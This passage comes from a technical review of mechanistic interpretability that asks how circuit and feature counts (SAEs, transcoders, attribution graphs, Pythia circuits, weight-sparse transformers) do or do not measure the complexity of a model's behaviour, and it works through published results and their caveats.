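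A linear probe can predict the ratings, with a correlation of 0.72 in Pythia-70M. A small neural network did barely better, at 0.74. AdaptiveK also reconstructed activations more accurately than SAEs with a fixed k and a similar number of active features. This suggests that some passages benefit from extra features and that the ratings help to identify them. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, because AdaptiveK also has a different training procedure, including an added sparsity penalty and a stage that adjusts the probe and the SAE together. A useful control would keep that procedure but assign the values of k to passages at random.

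A more direct test would be to train an SAE that applies the same thresholds to every text, then check whether more features are active on the passages with higher ratings. A positive result would be informative about how the model represents text, but it would concern the complexity of the passage, which can be very different from that of the mechanism the model uses. For example, the next token in a difficult physics paper may be a closing bracket, which a model can predict with a simple rule.

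## Attribution graphs: pruned size and the part left unexplained

An attribution graph narrows the count from all the features active on a token to those that influence one output. Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, developed the version that most later work uses and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Each graph describes how the model chose one token on one prompt, so its size could be read as a measure of how much of the model was involved in that choice.

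### Building the graph

The method starts by swapping the model's MLPs for a cross-layer transcoder, which gives a replacement model. The best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence.

A replacement model that matches the original only half the time isn't good enough to explain individual answers, so Ameisen and colleagues adjust it for each prompt. At every layer and token position, they add an error node for the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's reconstruction. As in relevance patching, they also freeze the scaling divisors and the attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from earlier ones. The adjusted model then gives exactly the same output as the original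 on that prompt.

The error nodes would produce this match with any transcoder, so it is not evidence that the transcoder is good. A better test is to disturb both models in the same way and compare the effects. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably in later layers.

With attention and the divisors frozen, features affect each other linearly. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

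a_s × w_st

where a_s is the activation of s and w_st is the change in t's input per unit of that activation. The incoming edges of t add up to its total input. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate next tokens.

### Pruning and the two scores

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most influential parts. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. In the resulting matrix A, each entry is the share of one node's input that comes directly from another. A² gives the influence along paths of two edges, A³ along paths of three, and so on. The total is

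B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes in an attribution graph by their influence on the output and keep the top ones until these account for 80 percent of the total influence. They prune the edges similarly, with a threshold of 98 percent. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. They call the thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making graphs small enough to read.

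Two scores measure how much of the graph's influence the features account for. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens without passing through an error node.

Suppose the output gets 80 percent of its input from one feature and 20 percent from an error node, and that feature gets 80 percent from a prompt token and 20 percent from another error node. Completeness is 0.8, because 80 percent of the input is explained at each step. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

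Pruned nodes count as error, so pruning lowers both scores. Ameisen and colleagues show this for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The node count does not level off as completeness increases. Going from 27 nodes to 55 takes about 2 extra nodes for each 0.01 of completeness, while going from 137 to 236 takes about 25. The graph for the acronym can have 27 nodes or 236 depending on how much of the computation we leave out, and the default of 55 has no special status.

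The transcoder's training also affects the final size. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organizations, who replicated and extended the method, advise training with an L0 about 5 to 10 times higher than the L0 wanted after pruning. Computer memory can also limit the size. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces only the 7,500 most influential feature nodes.

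### Shorter paths

Another measure of graph complexity is the average length of the paths from the prompt's tokens to the output. Ameisen and colleagues call it a natural metric because shorter paths give a reader fewer steps to follow. For a prompt with an analogy about capital cities, the average was 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaces them with layer 1 features that write directly to later layers, which makes the graph easier to read but may hide part of the mechanism. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of features then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge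 that it might also happen in the model, in which case the cross-layer graph is less accurate than the per-layer graph.

The shorter paths also require a dictionary with more weights. For the same total number of features, the number of decoder weights in a cross-layer transcoder is roughly that of per-layer transcoders multiplied by half the number of layers in the model, or about nine times as many for an 18-layer model. Neither path length nor the number of nodes accounts for these extra weights.

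Path length also affects the replacement score. On another prompt, the two kinds of transcoder had nearly the same completeness, 0.80 for cross-layer and 0.78 for per-layer, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. If each step keeps a share of the influence equal to the completeness score, 2.3 cross-layer steps keep 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 3.7 per-layer steps keep 0.78^3.7 = 0.40. These are close to the reported scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt. Much of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage may therefore come from having fewer steps at which to lose influence, rather than from explaining each step better.

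### Grouping features

A pruned graph is often still too large to understand, so researchers group features with similar roles into supernodes. In a graph for another acronym, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and letter cases. Only the word's initial D matters for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues group the three features into one supernode.

Grouping features into supernodes can change which part of a mechanism looks more complex. In the same graph, the supernode for putting a D first has six features, while the one for putting an A second has one. Placing the D therefore looks six times as complex as placing the A if we count features, but equally complex if we count supernodes.

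Ameisen and colleagues formed these groups by hand because they found no automated method that could produce all the groupings they needed. The members of a group also change from prompt to prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed twelve test prompts with "during", but because of feature splitting, no single feature was active on all twelve.

Newer tools automate the grouping. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* describes a 2026 pipeline in which language models sort features into supernodes, and *ADAG* (2026) presents one that clusters neurons and describes each cluster in words. Automation would make supernode counts easier to repeat, but the counts would still depend on how the pipeline defines a similar role. The first pipeline, for example, ignores each feature's layer, its position in the prompt and its connections to other features.

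### What the dictionary misses

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, an L0 (active features per token) of 88 and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7 percent. We don't know how many active features Haiku's transcoder would need to reach 11.5 percent, so we can learn little about the two models by comparing 88 with 235. Ameisen and colleagues also raised the sparsity penalty for Haiku's larger dictionaries, because L0 would otherwise have increased.

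Researchers sometimes call this unexplained part "dark matter". One possibility is that it consists of features that a larger dictionary would learn. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. For each SAE, they found the matrix b that best predicts its error from the original activations x, and used it to split the error in two:

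x − SAE(x) = b·x + nonlinear error

The linear part, b·x, explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variation in the error vector, depending on the SAE. In the middle layers of Gemma, wider SAEs with the same L0 had less linear error, while the nonlinear error accounted for a roughly constant share of the activations' variance. This suggests that features not yet learned are mostly in the linear part, and that widening the SAE alone won't remove the nonlinear part. Larger SAEs also tended to reconstruct poorly the same tokens that smaller ones did.

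The nonlinear part of the error seems to matter to the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added each kind of error to the model's activations, both damaged its predictions roughly in proportion to their size. But a new SAE trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed its target less well, and had less interpretable features, than one trained on the linear error. Allowing more active features reduced the nonlinear error, so an L0 has to be read together with the error that remains at that L0.

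More recent transcoders still leave much of the variance unexplained. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. Their best method used 360 active features per token and left 27 percent of the variance unexplained. On 100 prompts, it had an average completeness of 0.90 and a replacement score of 0.62. When they instead gave each layer 10 active features per token, for the same total, the replacement score fell to 0.58, and more than 40 percent of the variance in some middle layers was unexplained.

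The better method selects the 360 features from all layers together. Most middle layers received 12 to 14 features, while the last layer received fewer than one on average. Between layers 5 and 27, the number of features a layer received had a correlation of 0.85 with how hard the layer was to reconstruct using 10 features. The count therefore reflects something about the model, but not only reconstruction difficulty. The earliest layers received more features than expected from their low error, because features there can contribute to every later layer with little overhead.

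Reducing the residual substantially takes many more features. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the dictionary lowered the unexplained variance by about 11 percent of its value, and doubling the number of active features lowered it by about 9 percent. At those rates, halving the residual would take a dictionary about 76 times as large, or about 200 times as many active features. This is a long extrapolation, since their experiments varied each quantity by only a factor of four.

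But some of the missing variance may not matter to the model's behavior. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and passed their output through a learned linear correction. In Gemma 3 4B, this left more variance unexplained than transcoders did, yet it kept the model's predictions closer to the original. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to behavior. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders outperformed neurons, but they tested the neurons without such a correction.

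Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined 13 open-source transcoders and found many features that closely match a single neuron. These are a small share of the features in most dictionaries but about half or more of the active features in late layers. The other features vary more between training runs. A count of active features in a late layer is therefore partly a count of neurons, and the rest of the count depends more on which transcoder is used.

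A transcoder can improve on one score and get worse on another. When Lindsey and colleagues trained GPT-2 transcoders further to match the model's predictions, the KL divergence improved from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705.

On some prompts, the residual contains nearly everything researchers want to explain. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled letters and erratic capitals, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. They note that such text is unlike most of the transcoder's training data. Because so few features describe the scrambled words, a count of features alone could make this request look simpler to read than a plainly worded one. Counting error nodes as well wouldn't help much, since each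 adds only one to the total.

Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has "can't answer" features that known names suppress. To explain why it answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know why those features are off, but by default they don't appear in the graph.

### When the work happens in attention

A graph can have few error nodes and still omit the main computation. One test prompt mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and breaks off in the next sentence, just after a second "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly continues with "Sally", and the graph shows edges directly from features for "Sally" to the output. This graph is about as simple as a graph can be, but it explains very little because it doesn't show how the model selected which earlier word to copy.

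Models usually continue repeated text with induction heads, which look for a previous occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. The method freezes each head's attention pattern, which determines where the head looks. The graph is simple because it leaves out the hard part, which is how the head finds the earlier word. The same thing happens when Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as the right year.

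Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention. A head's attention score depends on the activations q at the position that is looking and k at the position it might look at. It equals q·Wk, where W is a matrix belonging to the head. If SAE features describe both sides, so that q is a sum of terms aᵢuᵢ and k is a sum of terms bⱼvⱼ, the score becomes

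Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼ(uᵢ·Wvⱼ) + terms for biases and SAE errors

Each term in the sum is the contribution of one pair of features. In the Sally example, the important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" in these heads, Haiku predicted generic names for aunts instead.

Explaining attention makes the count much larger. With 100 active features at each of two positions, a single head has 10,000 possible feature pairs, although most presumably contribute little. The number of heads involved is also uncertain. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads to stop the copying, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention patterns of the others. They suspect that later heads compensate when their patterns aren't frozen,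 as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 Small.

The new graphs also use different units, so their node counts are not directly comparable with those of the old graphs. Kamath and colleagues switched from transcoders to SAEs on the residual stream because the alternatives they tried produced graphs dominated by error nodes. But the switch makes effects through the MLPs nonlinear, so an explanation may be more specific to its prompt.

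For open models, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of Qwen3-1.7B that include sparse attention features developed by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. Another approach is to change the model, and *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* describes a 2025 experiment that made GPT-2's attention sparser through further training. Across ten graphs, explaining 90 percent of the attribution took 16.1 times fewer position pairs than in the original model, but only 3.4 times fewer heads. The apparent gain in simplicity therefore depends heavily on whether we count position pairs or heads.

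### Many features, one curve

A large number of features can also describe something simple. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, its graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. The last-digit path includes a "lookup table" feature, which is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

Ameisen and colleagues explain why an intermediate step like this is necessary. Suppose a feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. Such a feature therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, so the model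 needs another layer of features in between.

There are 55 possible pairs of last digits, ignoring order, but the graph for 36 + 59 needs only the addition table's entry for 6 and 9. Lindsey and colleagues call such graphs execution traces, because each shows the steps for one input instead of the general algorithm. We therefore can't infer the size of the table from the size of the graph. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features are prominent across all two-digit additions.

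Other researchers have found that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, similar to the rotations in the modular addition networks. Adding last digits then means adding angles, which takes far fewer words to describe than a table of pairs. Lindsey and colleagues write that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures because they are trained to preserve information, not geometry. The helix is probably not the whole explanation, however. Ameisen and colleagues point out that some important features, such as those for numbers starting with 95, don't fit a periodic description.

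A clearer case comes from Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, who studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model has to keep track of how many characters it has used since the last line break. The researchers describe its representation of this number in several ways:

| Description of the character count | Size |
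|---|---|
| Position along a curve | 1 dimension |
| Space containing 95 percent of the variation between counts | 6 dimensions |
| Features active at one time | 2–3 |
| Features in total | 10 |
| Separate classifiers for each count from 1 to 150 | 150 |

Each of the ten features is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. The ranges overlap, and together they cover the curve. The relative strengths of neighboring active features show where on the curve the model is.

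Using the curve also shortens the description of the next step. The model represents the line's width on a second curve, and certain attention heads rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Describing the same operation with features takes a long list of interactions between count features and width features. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra length a "complexity tax" on the interpretation.

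The researchers confirmed that the model uses this representation by replacing the six-dimensional part of its activations with the average for a different count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break. One dimension is still too small a measure of complexity, because it leaves out how the curve bends through six dimensions. The researchers also needed the features to find the curve, after their attempts without them had made little progress.

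This feature count may be fairly stable, unlike many others. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into similar ranges, although some features split further by line width. But ten stable features are still parts of one curve, so counting them would overstate how many separate things the model represents.

It is unclear how often such a compact description exists. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (ICML 2026), Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models, using bracket depth, indentation, table position and number size. They found one-dimensional curves covered by features when the model could compute the quantity locally from token identity. When the model had to combine information across positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

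## The same task in models of different sizes

Most of the counts so far varied within a single model. Comparing two learned goals also means comparing two networks, and the easiest case is a single task in several models of one family. If a count measures how complex the behavior is, it should stay about the same as the model grows.

### More heads in the same roles

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) counted circuit nodes (attention heads and MLPs) in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open models that share a general design and a training dataset. The four tasks were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, the later-year task, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. For each task, they ranked the edges with EAP-IG and looked for the smallest circuit that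 reached 80 percent of the full model's performance, starting from at most 5 percent of the edges. They repeated this at 154 points during training and averaged the node counts.

Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and node count was 0.9 for the years task, 0.72 for the indirect object and agreement tasks, and 0.6 for the pronoun task. These figures come from at most six models, and with six, a correlation below about 0.81 isn't significant at the 5 percent level. The averages also include early points in training, when the models could not yet do the tasks and the circuits meant little.

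The extra nodes don't seem to do anything new. Tigges and colleagues examined indirect object identification in detail and found that every model from 160 million parameters up follows much the same steps, using name movers and S-inhibition heads like those in GPT-2 Small. In the larger models, more heads play the same role. The node count therefore rises while the algorithm stays roughly the same, much as a single frequency occupied dozens of neurons in the modular addition network.

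### The number rises while the share falls

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examines a simpler task in five Pythia models. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors, and then the first five words again. The model must then predict the sixth word. The researchers used ACDC to find 15 circuits per model, for words of different frequencies. On average, the circuits kept 30.9 percent of the edges in Pythia-70m and only 2.8 percent in Pythia-1.4b, which could make it seem that copying uses a far smaller share of a larger model.

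To turn these shares into numbers, we need to know how many edges each model has. In Pythia, the heads and the MLP in a layer work side by side and don't read each other's output. A layer with h heads has n = h + 1 nodes, and each node can receive an edge from every node in every earlier layer. This gives n² edges for each pair of layers, and L layers form L(L − 1)/2 pairs. Each node also has one edge from the input and one to the output, and a final edge runs directly from input to output:

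edges = n² · L(L − 1)/2 + 2nL + 1

Pythia-70m has 6 layers with 8 heads each, so n is 9 and the total is 81 × 15 + 108 + 1 = 1,324. Pythia-1.4b has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so n is 17 and the total is 289 × 276 + 816 + 1 = 80,581. Both match the totals that Bayat Makou and colleagues report. Multiplying these totals by the shares gives about 410 edges for the smaller model's circuit and 2,260 for the larger's. The circuit's edge count rises by a factor of 5.5, but its share falls by a factor of 11 because the number of possible edges rises by a factor of 61.

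The same researchers also found circuits for subject-verb agreement:

| Model | Layers × heads per layer | Possible edges | Share kept for copying | Edges kept for copying | Edges kept for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 6 × 8 | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 | 30 |
| Pythia-160m | 12 × 12 | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 | 99 |
| Pythia-410m | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 | 133 |
| Pythia-1b | 16 × 8 | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 | 151 |
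| Pythia-1.4b | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 | 386 |

The agreement circuit grows with every increase in parameters, but the copying circuit doesn't. Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b have the same number of possible edges, so comparing their circuits by edge count or by share of possible edges gives the same result. From the smaller model to the larger, the copying circuit shrinks by about a third while the agreement circuit nearly triples.

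The shrinkage probably comes from the search settings. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose the ACDC threshold separately for each model, and the threshold for Pythia-1.4b was one step higher than the one for Pythia-410m, so ACDC removed more edges. In the runs that set the thresholds, the KL divergence from the full model was 0.50 for Pythia-1.4b and 0.29 for Pythia-410m. One step changes circuit size by a factor of two to three, so at the smaller model's threshold, the Pythia-1.4b circuit would have roughly 4,500 to 6,800 edges, more than the Pythia-410m circuit. The same correction would make the Pythia-1b circuit larger than the Pythia-160m circuit.

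Copying takes more edges than agreement in all five models, but the ratio varies from about 6 to 27. Even the consistent ranking may be weak evidence about complexity, because the two tests differ. To succeed, a copying circuit must rank the exact word above every other token, while an agreement circuit only has to rank the correct one of "is" and "are" above the other.

### Why neither normalization is neutral

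Suppose a small model copies words with one previous-token head that feeds one induction head, so its circuit has one edge. A larger model with three times as many heads might use the same mechanism but spread each role over three heads, which makes nine edges. The number of possible edges is also about nine times as large, so the circuit's share of possible edges stays about the same, and this share is the better measure of complexity. But the larger model might instead keep one head in each role and use the additional heads for other things. Then the circuit still has one edge while its share falls to about a ninth, so the number of edges is the better measure.

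Choosing a normalization therefore means assuming how a mechanism spreads as the network grows, which is part of what we want to find out. The copying circuits fit neither assumption. Between Pythia-70m and Pythia-1.4b, the number of heads and MLPs rises from 54 to 408, while the number of edges kept per head or MLP falls from 7.6 to 5.5. By raw edge count, copying is 5.5 times as complex in the larger model. It is about three quarters as complex if we divide by the number of heads and MLPs, and one eleventh as complex if we divide by the number of possible edges.

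Limiting circuits to a fixed share of a model's edges can also make the number of edges in them grow with model size. If Tigges and colleagues' limit of 5 percent applied to edges counted in this way, it would allow 66 edges in Pythia-70m and about 4,000 in Pythia-1.4b. This limit could explain some of the growth they found.

The heads also differ in size. A head in Pythia-410m works with 64 numbers at each position, and one in Pythia-1b works with 256.

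### Three to eleven induction heads

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) reports that the circuit for a similar kind of copying hardly grows. Xu tested models on random sequences in which a token A is followed by B and appears again at the end. An induction head should attend to B. Xu selected the heads that gave B's position at least 50 times as much attention as an average position, then ablated them together.

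| Model | Induction heads | Total heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style model, 124 million parameters | 3–6 | 144 |
| Pythia-410m | 11 | 384 |
| Pythia-1b | 3 | 128 |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 256 |
| OLMoE, which uses 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time | 4 | 256 |

These counts are compatible with the thousands of edges in Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits, which have to do the task with everything else ablated. Xu's heads only have to be necessary for the behavior, and many other components can be necessary too. In the three models with about a billion active parameters, ablating 8 or 9 previous-token heads also nearly eliminated the behavior. In Pythia-1b, none of these previous-token heads are among the three induction heads, so counting both kinds would give 11 heads instead of 3.

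The number of heads also depends on the attention threshold. In Pythia-1b, a threshold of 50 gives 3 heads, one of 30 gives 6, and one of 10 gives 11. Ablating these sets removes 94, 99 and 100 percent of the model's accuracy, respectively. Changing the threshold in this one model therefore produces the same range, 3 to 11, that Xu reports across models.

Xu concludes that the circuit grows more slowly than the total number of heads. But Pythia-1b has only a third as many heads as Pythia-410m, although it has more parameters. Induction heads make up 2.3 percent of all heads in Pythia-1b and 2.9 percent in Pythia-410m, so their share varies less between these two models than the number of induction heads does. The evidence for slower growth comes mainly from the OLMo models, where the share is 1.2 to 1.6 percent.

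Before any ablation, these models gave the right token on only 1 to 5 percent of the sequences, except for the GPT-2-style model, which was right on 16 percent. The four largest Pythia models in the other study, which were given five repeated words instead of one, were right at least 92.9 percent of the time. Xu did confirm on ordinary web text that OLMoE's four heads matter much more for copying than random heads from the same layers.

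### Circuits that change between samples

The circuit may also be less clearly defined in a larger model. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search with new samples of words of similar frequency, 68 to 73 percent of the edges in Pythia-70m appeared in all three runs, compared with 21 to 27 percent in Pythia-1.4b. The circuits still worked about equally well on each other's samples. Many edges seem interchangeable, and small differences between samples determine which of them ACDC keeps.

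Word frequency also affected circuit size. In Pythia-410m, the circuits for the rarer words had about 3,950 edges and those for the most common words had 3,300. But edges found for only one frequency group helped almost as much with words in the other groups, and the researchers found no reliable evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

About 300 edges in Pythia-70m and 610 in Pythia-1.4b appear for all five frequency groups of prompts, so counting only those gives a twofold increase instead of a 5.5-fold one. However, these edges alone retain 71 percent of the circuit's accuracy in the smaller model and only 14 percent in the larger one. Keeping edges that appear for at least three of the five groups recovers at least 99 percent of the lost accuracy in the four larger models.

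### Parts that serve many tasks

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether the same parts of a circuit recur across prompts for a task (consistency) and whether those parts matter more for that task than for others (specificity). They studied six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and multiple-choice science questions, in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every node and kept the top K percent as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit is the set of nodes that appear in at least P percent of the prompts' circuits. The main results use K = 10 and P = 50.

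The choice of K largely determines circuit size. When the nodes are heads and MLPs, every prompt's circuit has 24 nodes in Gemma 2 2B and 119 in Qwen3-4B, because each circuit contains a tenth of the model's nodes.

Using EAP-IG, Li and Subramani found that circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent across a task's prompts but not specific to the task. In the median case, the task's circuit contained 88.6 percent of a prompt's circuit, but ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. EAP-IG's circuits of neurons were specific but not consistent, with a median overlap of 3.9 percent and an accuracy gap of 29.4 points. Li and Subramani also tried relevance patching. The circuits of heads and MLPs that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23 percent of their combined nodes, while those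 that EAP-IG found for two different tasks shared 56 percent.

If most of a circuit serves other tasks too, it is unclear how much of its size belongs to the behavior in question. For predicting what training will favor, the relevant part is what a behavior adds to the machinery already there. An obvious estimate is the part of a circuit that another task's circuit doesn't contain. For indirect object identification, averaged over the five other tasks, this gives:

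| Model | Heads and MLPs in the circuit | Shared with another task | Not shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98 | 54 | 44 |

The behavior takes 4.5 times as many components in Qwen as in Gemma if we count the whole circuit, and 22 times as many if we count only the unshared part. Neither ratio is good evidence about complexity, since both depend on K. The unshared parts also aren't specific to their tasks, for the most part. Li and Subramani ablated them separately, using circuits made of nodes that appear for every prompt, and for most tasks this damaged the other tasks at least as much as the task itself. The exception was addition, which lost 95 percent of its accuracy when its unshared part was ablated, while the other tasks lost 25 percent.

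Dividing the shared components among the tasks that use them doesn't solve the problem. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to all six circuits, so each task's share would be about three. But a language model can do thousands of tasks, and the share would approach zero as researchers tested more of them.

Tasks can also share a component without sharing a computation. Of those 17 components, 14 are MLPs, each with thousands of neurons, and different tasks may use different neurons in the same MLP. Li and Subramani found almost no overlap between most tasks' neuron circuits. The computation that a behavior adds may therefore be inside the shared MLPs, where counting components can't reveal it.

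Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorized table after another. The copying circuits had 73 to 91 edges, and the table circuits had 29 to 47. Ablation showed that the table depended on the MLPs. Storing more entries in an MLP doesn't by itself add edges, so the smaller count doesn't mean that the table is simpler.

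Counting neurons or learned features makes the circuits more specific, but then it is unclear whether to count the parts in one prompt's circuit or in the whole task's. In Gemma 2 2B, a single prompt's circuit has about 24,000 neurons because the researchers took 10 percent of all neurons. The circuit for a whole task has 2,242 neurons on average, or 226 nodes when it is built from SAE features. This tenfold difference doesn't show that features are more concise, because the researchers took 10 percent of a much smaller pool for features, counting only those that received a score on that prompt.

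The parts of a circuit that recur across prompts can leave out what defines the task. For indirect object identification, 256 features appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. Ablating all of them left accuracy at 100 percent, but ablating each prompt's own top features greatly reduced the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

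### Comparing like with like

Comparing models within one family removes some of these problems. For example, the Pythia models share their training data and basic design, so a difference in circuit size between them is less likely to come from either. Researchers can control training more closely by comparing models that differ only in how they were trained, but a single family is enough to study the effect of size.

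Faithfulness also has to match, for example in final accuracy or in proportional loss. Ablating 6 induction heads lowers Pythia-1b's accuracy to 0.05 percent, and ablating 2 is enough to reach the same level in OLMo 1B. For about the same proportional loss, ablating 3 heads removes 94 percent of Pythia-1b's accuracy, and ablating 2 removes 95 percent of OLMo 1B's. The ratio of head counts is 3 when we match final accuracy and 1.5 when we match proportional loss, because Pythia-1b started with four times the accuracy.

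The same issue arises when a circuit must recover 80 percent of the full model's performance, the standard Tigges and colleagues used. This standard is sensible when the full models perform about equally well, as most of theirs did by the end of training. But Pythia-70m copies only 30 to 67 percent of words correctly, depending on their frequency. A circuit that recovers 80 percent of Pythia-70m's accuracy doesn't perform the same behavior as one that recovers 80 percent of a nearly perfect score.

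The test must also ablate the same things in each model. Many studies leave all of a component's outgoing edges intact if the circuit uses any of them, which is more lenient than keeping only the edges in the circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used the lenient test on the edges common to all frequency groups, accuracy rose by 0.22 in Pythia-70m and by 0.85 in Pythia-1.4b, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two circuits with equal scores on the lenient test could therefore have very different scores on the strict one, and the lenient test would raise scores most in larger models.

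Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b are the best candidates for such a comparison, since they have the same number of layers, heads and possible edges. One could run the same search on both at many thresholds, combine several samples, and compare circuit sizes at equal KL divergence. The units would still differ somewhat, because each head has 128 dimensions in Pythia-1.4b and 64 in Pythia-410m.

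## Matched pairs of models: weight-sparse training and adversarial training

Models of different sizes usually differ in ability too, which makes their circuits hard to compare. Another approach compares two models that perform equally well but were trained differently. If a count measures the complexity of a behavior, it should be about the same in both.

### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In an ordinary (dense) model, every neuron reads from every coordinate of the residual stream, so the model can easily spread a concept over many coordinates. A neuron with only a few nonzero weights can read only a few coordinates, so training favors representing each concept in a small number of them.

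After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps starts at 100 percent and shrinks over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, then continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

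The circuit search learns masks much as Edge Pruning does, but for nodes instead of edges. It penalizes each node that stays on and replaces the activation of every other node with its mean over the training text. Each node is a single neuron, one coordinate of a head's queries, keys or values, or one residual coordinate that a layer reads or writes. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The circuit has to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right token.

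On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with a similar loss on the training text. Circuits in both models had to reach the same absolute loss, which avoids requiring 80 percent of two different scores.

Making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but makes it worse at predicting code. Making it wider, with the same number of nonzero weights, shrinks its circuits and improves its predictions. An edge count misses a downside of widening, which is that it takes more bits to specify which weights are nonzero.

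### A circuit with nine edges

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A neuron in the first MLP, the "quote detector", is active on both kinds of opening quotation mark. A second neuron there is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. In layer 10, an attention head uses the quote detector as its key, which determines where it attends, and the second neuron as its value, which determines what it copies. The head's output at the end of the string favors the matching mark.

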